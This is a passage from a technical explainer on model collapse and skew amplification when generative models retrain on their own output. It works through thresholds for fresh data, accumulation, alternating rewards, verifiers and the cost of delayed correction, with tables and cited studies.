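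For two outputs sampled at temperature T, the largest slope is 1/T, so the condition becomes q > 1 − T. A loop that samples at 0.8 needs more than 20% fresh data, and one that samples at 0.9 needs more than 10%. The majority-of-three loop has a largest slope of 1.5, so it needs more than a third. A classifier that always gives the most likely label has a vertical step in its curve, so no share of fresh data below 100% meets the condition.

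The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. When users picked lists from 60% of mixed pairs, the largest slope was 1.2, which gives a threshold of 17%, but any positive share of human answers was enough to give that loop a single destination. A loop with a single destination can still settle at a bad one. The table shows the share of lists in the model's output after a loop at T = 0.8 has settled, starting from data with 55% lists.

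| Fresh share of each round's data | People use lists 50% of the time | People use lists 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 93% | 94% |
| 20% | 50%, very slowly | 78% |
| 30% | 50% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |

With 10% fresh human data, the loop still locks in. A model that starts out using lists 45% of the time ends at 7%, even when the human data is balanced. With 30% fresh data there is no lock-in, but the model still exaggerates human habits. If people use lists 55% of the time, the model uses them 64% of the time. A developer who wants the output to match human answers closely has to use much more fresh data than is needed to prevent lock-in, or make the sampling more faithful.

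It is also wise to allow for error in the estimated slope. If the estimate is 1.25 with a standard error of 0.05, the slope could plausibly be 1.35, which would raise the threshold from 20% to 26%.

New web text may also be only partly fresh data. The Pew Research Center's estimate suggests that AI has influenced 35% of it. If that part has the same skew as the developer's own model, a training set with 30% new web text would contain 19.5% fresh data, just below the threshold for T = 0.8.

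### A trace of outside data against drift

A loop that copies its data perfectly has a slope of 1, so any share of fresh data brings the slope below 1. This is why even a small outside source prevents collapse in Borkar's proof. If the source supplies a fraction *a* of each round's samples, the expected distribution moves a fraction *a* of the remaining distance toward the source's distribution every round, so it converges to that distribution for any positive *a*.

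Individual runs still fluctuate, so their samples are noisier than the same number of independent samples from the source. Borkar calls this "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, calculate how large the fluctuations are. They study exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the two-style assistant. In each round, the model generates M samples and an outside source adds m more. When M is large, the long-run probability of finding the loop at parameters θ is proportional to

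prior(θ)² · e^(−2m · KL),

where KL is the divergence between the outside source and the model. The first factor applies only if training uses a prior over the parameters.

M does not appear in the formula because a larger M weakens the pull of the outside items and the sampling noise equally. For the assistant without a prior, the share of lists follows a Beta(2mp, 2m(1 − p)) distribution. With one outside answer per round from a balanced source, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely in the long run. Ten per round reduce the standard deviation to 11 percentage points, and 100 reduce it to 3.5, whether the model generates ten thousand answers or ten billion.

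Rare traits need more outside answers per round to keep them from disappearing. With ten per round, a trait found in 1% of human answers has a share below 0.1% about half of the time. With 100, this happens about 2% of the time.

Jangjoo and colleagues checked the formula on a toy model from physics with ten two-valued variables. They retrained it ten million times on 50 of its own samples plus one outside sample, and it never collapsed. In a version where the variables interact, a prior or an equivalent regularisation penalty also prevented collapse, without any outside data. But a prior pulls the model toward whatever it favours, so it may replace a skew caused by chance with one caused by the method. In a model of event counts, a prior that favoured low counts failed to stop the average from falling to zero, and preventing that required outside data.

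None of this protects a loop that amplifies. At T = 0.8, the push away from an even split does not weaken as the dataset grows, but the pull of a fixed number of fresh items does. Stopping amplification therefore depends on the share of fresh items in the dataset, whereas controlling drift depends only on their number. If each round has a million answers, 100 fresh ones are plenty to control drift, but stopping amplification would take more than 200,000.

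### Keeping the original data

Accumulation is the easiest way to keep outside data in training, because the original human examples never leave the pool. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) provides the main evidence for it. The study trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. At both temperatures tested, 0.3 and 1, replacing the old data each round raised the error on held-out stories over the rounds, while accumulating data kept the error level or lowered it.

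Accumulation also gives later models more data to learn from, which could have explained the difference. As a control, the researchers replaced the old data with purely synthetic sets that grew just as fast. Error still rose, though more slowly.

Their analysis of linear models explains why. Under accumulation, the noise from round i has a weight of about 1/i in the pool, so it adds variance in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the control, each round adds variance in proportion to 1/i, so the total grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

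The remedy worked less well for an image model trained on faces. Its error kept rising under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement, and its pictures lost details such as glasses. More importantly for skews, the bound applies to accumulated noise and does not lower the slope. A model's average error can stay level while the share of one trait changes a lot.

A developer can get more from the same human data by giving it a fixed weight in every round instead of letting new text dilute it. The data then counts toward q in the threshold without the developer having to collect more. However, the model sees the same examples repeatedly, the examples go out of date, and any skew in them becomes permanent.

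Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, tested this design with several models that also learned from one another. They fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model, each on a different set of maths or science questions. For 15 rounds, each copy trained on a mixture of its original data and text generated by all three. Error rose as the synthetic share approached 100%. With an even mixture, the copies improved at one another's subjects. One copy's loss on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2, the level of the copy fine-tuned for that task. However, the copies' performance on each task became nearly identical.

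Output from other developers' models can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but it is a poor substitute for the human data that the threshold requires. If several assistants all sample at temperature 0.8 and train only on their pooled output, the differences between them disappear after one round, but their shared skew grows exactly as it would in a single model.

### Guarantees for contaminated training

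New human text keeps arriving mixed with text from models, and developers cannot reliably separate the two. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) proves that repeated retraining on such a mixture can still converge to the true distribution. In its setup, each round adds real samples and samples from the latest model to a pool that keeps everything, and the next model trains on the whole pool.

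If a fraction q of the new data is real, the model's distance from the truth after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as the slower of t^(−q) and t^(−r), where r is the rate at which the same kind of model would learn from purely real data. If q equals r, the bound has an extra logarithmic factor. When q is less than r, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds if half of each batch is real, and about a thousand times as many if 10% is real, as the growth law for urns also predicts.

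The theorem assumes that a model's learning error shrinks steadily as its dataset grows, for any distribution it learns. A loop that samples at a low temperature breaks this assumption, because the sharpening does not shrink as the dataset grows. Wang, Niu and Li also leave out human curation and RLHF, and they say that training on cross-entropy, the standard objective for language models, does not directly satisfy their conditions. The guarantee therefore applies to loops that copy their data faithfully, where it is least needed.

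#### When the fresh data are biased

If the real samples always have the same bias, the loop converges to that biased distribution at the same rate as it would to an unbiased one. Suppose half of answers should use lists, but the people whose answers the developer collects use them 60% of the time. A copying loop will settle at 60% and go no higher, but more data from those people will not correct it.

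If the developer gradually removes the bias from new samples, the loop converges to the truth, and early biased rounds have no permanent effect. Convergence is then only as fast as the slowest of three processes: the model's learning, the supply of real data, or the removal of the bias. Recruiting more representative writers helps little if they supply only a tiny fraction of each batch.

An amplifying loop magnifies bias in the fresh data. In the table for T = 0.8, when people used lists 55% of the time, the model ended up using them 64% of the time, even with 30% fresh data. For such loops, a small bias in the human sample is worth fixing before the developer pays for a bigger sample.

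Wang, Niu and Li tested the effect of correcting biased data only in simulations with known distributions, where the measured rates broadly matched the theory. They also retrained a 125-million-parameter GPT model for 50 rounds on its own output, with and without Wikipedia text. Without real text, the variety of the model's output fell almost to zero, but when 10% of the training text was real, variety held up and the model kept getting better at predicting held-out articles. This is good evidence against collapse, but the predictions would probably have improved somewhat anyway, since every round included Wikipedia passages that the model had not yet trained on. The GPT experiment did not track any skew.

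### Alternating between conflicting rewards

A developer can counteract selection by adding fresh data from outside the loop, or can change the selection itself. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that switches at random between two rewards.

For each item in the next training set, the model draws a menu of candidates. The developer uses the first reward with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w, and picks a candidate by Luce's rule. With very large menus, one round changes the probability of output x to

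p′(x) = p(x) · [w · e^(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − w) · e^(r₂(x))/Z₂],

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂). As one style becomes common, the average score on its own reward rises, which shrinks the advantage it gets from that reward. A style that has become rare gets a large boost whenever the developer uses the reward that favours it.

The two-style assistant shows how well this works. Suppose the first reward scores lists higher than paragraphs by some gap, the second scores paragraphs higher by the same gap, and κ = e^(−gap). Setting p′ equal to p gives the long-run share of lists:

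[w · (1 + κ) − κ]/(1 − κ).

If the result is below 0 or above 1, one style disappears.

| Weight w on the reward that favours lists | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 70% | 52% | 51% |
| 60% | 100% | 72% | 61% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

When the rewards disagree strongly, the loop's output splits between them roughly according to their weights, which the developer still has to choose. Falahati and colleagues prove this in general and call κ "leakage", because it measures how much each reward still reinforces the outputs that the other scores highest. They also show that, in the limit of no leakage, the split is the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise between parties with different amounts of influence.

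The method is fragile when the rewards disagree only weakly. At a gap of 0.1, both styles survive only if the weight w is between 47.5% and 52.5%. Even with equal weights, the slope at an even split is 0.9975, so each round of retraining removes only about 0.25% of a small deviation from that split.

The number of outputs to choose from also matters, because choosing a reward at random is equivalent to choosing a rater at random, so the 1/K rule for raters who disagree applies. With pairs of outputs and strong preferences, any weight other than exactly 50% leads to a takeover.

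A third kind of output can also displace both favourites. Suppose each reward gives its favourite style a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, while a mixed style, a paragraph containing a short list, scores 0.7 on both. With equal weights and an even split between the favourites, the average of e^r is 1.86 on each reward, and the mixed style has e^0.7 = 2.01. Its share therefore grows by 8% in the first round, and it eventually replaces the other two. Users may be content with the mixed style, but the outputs lose their variety. The proof excludes this case by assumption. In a simulation with two separate peaks of reward, Falahati and colleagues found that the output merged into a compromise once the peaks were less than about 2 units apart.

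#### Tests on images and text

Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 set-up of Ferbach and colleagues, with rewards for different classes of picture. After 25 rounds, they measured the entropy of the classes, which is 0 if every picture belongs to one class and 2.3 if all ten classes are equally common. The entropy was 0.03 with a single reward, 1.10 with two equally weighted rewards, and 1.69 with five, with better picture quality too. Some of the increase in entropy was due to the design of the experiment, since each extra reward favoured another class.

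Unequal weights preserved much less diversity than the theory for strongly opposed rewards predicts. A 30–70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, but the measured value was 0.04, so almost all the output came from one class. Leakage or a small menu could explain this. Giving a minority 30% of the weight may therefore not preserve 30% of the output.

In another test, the rewards came from three neural networks that score how appealing a picture is. Using all three preserved quality and variety best. When the researchers left one out, variation in its score fell to about the level reached with a single reward. The method therefore protects only the preferences that a developer thinks to include.

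They also retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds on answers selected for helpfulness, safety or both. Selecting for only one made the other worse, while alternating between them kept both at competitive levels. About 60% of two-word sequences were distinct when alternating, compared with 47% to 49% when selecting for only one. Perplexity on held-out text still rose, but by less, so alternating slowed the decline in text quality without stopping it.

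### Verifying synthetic data before reuse

Another way to change selection is to discard bad outputs before they reach the training set. The verifier that does this may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how good it has to be. Suppose a verifier keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if the generator's error rate is below

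1/(1 + ψ/φ).

If a verifier keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, most of the data it keeps will be correct as long as the generator is wrong less than 75% of the time. This threshold is called the breakdown point. For example, if the generator is wrong 60% of the time, the filtered data will be two-thirds correct. Feng and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier with unlimited data, accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% as the generator's error rate falls below the breakdown point, because the classifier learns whichever label is in the majority. Accuracy changes more gradually in real models.

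Checking a model's answers before training on them can greatly improve the next model. Feng and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space. In 60% of cases, at least one of the network's 50 candidate answers was accurate to within 1%, but its top-ranked answer was that accurate in only 19% of cases. A new network trained on ten million unfiltered answers was worse than the original, whereas training on answers that a perfect verifier had checked nearly doubled the accuracy.

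A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a news-summary task, a fine-tuned Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, a version of Llama 2, but using it to select among the generator's summaries worked no better than choosing at random. Selecting the summaries that were most predictable under the generator's own probabilities worked better, and training on them produced a model that outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to using more news articles than the generator had trained on. They ran only one round of retraining. Keeping the most predictable outputs in every round sharpens the distribution, much as sampling at a low temperature does.

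#### Whose errors the verifier brings in

Over many rounds of retraining, the verifier's mistakes determine where the model settles. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The verifier has its own estimate of the relationship and rejects any synthetic point too far from it. At first this helps, because it removes noise that the first model picked up from a small dataset. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate regardless of the original data, and a stricter filter changes only the speed of convergence.

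Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. Its digits became comparable in sharpness to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degraded badly. The verifier supplied information that the 500 images lacked. Their theory predicts that these gains level off, and may reverse, unless the verifier is unbiased.

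A verifier can amplify a skew even if it never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers written as lists and 85% of equally correct answers written as paragraphs, perhaps because its parser handles lists better. Each round of replacement then multiplies the odds of a list by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and the share of lists rises from 55% to 90% in 35 rounds. Measuring the quality of the accepted answers would not reveal the skew. The developer would have to compare acceptance rates between styles, and could then stop the amplification by keeping the same fraction of each.

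Checking outputs against something outside the loop is safer than relying on a model's preferences. For example, whether a program passes a unit test depends little on its style. Wang, Cai and colleagues use human text as the verifier in their rejection-sampling remedy, so the human author's biases enter the loop instead of a model's.

### The cost of acting late

Accumulation makes a delayed correction expensive. Suppose a dataset of N items has a trait with share x₀, and the developer adds fresh items in which the share is p until the overall share reaches x. The number of items needed is

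N · (x₀ − x)/(x − p).

To bring lists down from 90% to 60% with balanced data, the developer must add 0.3/0.1 = 3 times as much data as the existing dataset contains. The table gives the amount needed at different stages, as a multiple of the dataset's size when the developer acts.

| Share of lists when the developer acts | Balanced data to reach 60% | Balanced data to reach 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.5 times | 2 times |
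| 75% | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 3 times | 7 times |

The true cost of waiting is higher, because the dataset itself has usually grown in the meantime.

These figures also assume that the developer stops adding model output during the correction. If the developer keeps adding it and the model copies its data perfectly, the deviation shrinks in proportion to n^(−q), where n is the factor by which the dataset grows and q is the share of new data that is fresh. Getting from 90% to 60% then requires the dataset to grow 16-fold if half of the new data is fresh, and about a thousandfold if a fifth is.

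The developer needs less new data if it leans the other way. If the new examples are all paragraphs, adding half as many as the existing dataset contains is enough. The developer could also collect no new data and count each existing paragraph six times, although the uneven weights leave the dataset about as informative as one half its size. Both methods require a label for the trait, and reweighting also requires enough surviving paragraphs. If 399 of 400 answers are lists, reweighting only makes the model imitate the one remaining paragraph.

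When each round's data replaces the old data instead of being added to it, one round of balanced data fully corrects the skew if training starts from the original weights. Some of the skew may remain if training continues from the previous round's weights.

A lasting correction has to bring the slope below 1 as well as correct the share, because correcting the share does not change the slope. If the developer brings the share of lists down to 60% and then resumes retraining on the model's own output at T = 0.8, with replacement and no fresh data, the share passes 90% again in eight rounds.

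### The interventions compared

The table sets these interventions beside those from earlier sections. "Calibration" here means making outputs behave like samples from the training data.

| Intervention | What it counters | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data above 1 − 1/s | Amplification | Follows from the slope test; mixing in real data limited skews in image and news experiments | A large, continuing supply of human data, whose own bias remains |
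| A few outside items per round | Drift to a single output | Proofs by Borkar and Jangjoo and colleagues; simulations | Small, but shares still fluctuate and rare traits need more |
| Accumulation | Drift, and the speed of amplification | Language, molecule and image models in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* | Storage and computation; later corrections also take longer |
| Alternating rewards | Takeover by one preference | Proof and small-model experiments by Falahati and colleagues | Large menus, nearly balanced weights, and a reward for every preference worth keeping |
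| Verification | Learning from wrong outputs | One-round tests by Feng and colleagues; repeated rounds by Yi and colleagues | A reliable verifier, whose skew replaces the model's |
| Calibration | Sharpening | Bound and experiments by Taori and Hashimoto; one Qwen3 run by Sumit and colleagues | Lower accuracy for classifiers; less coherent text from some models |
| Visit-probability correction | Records that exist only where a model sent someone | Simulations by Ensign and colleagues | Some random visits, and noisy estimates for places with few |
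| Regularisation | Predictions that strongly fulfil themselves | Hardt's proof for mostly linear responses | Predictions that are too small |
| Weight resets | Preference pushes that add up in the weights | Preference experiments by Roe and colleagues | Repeated training, and the loss of earlier improvements |
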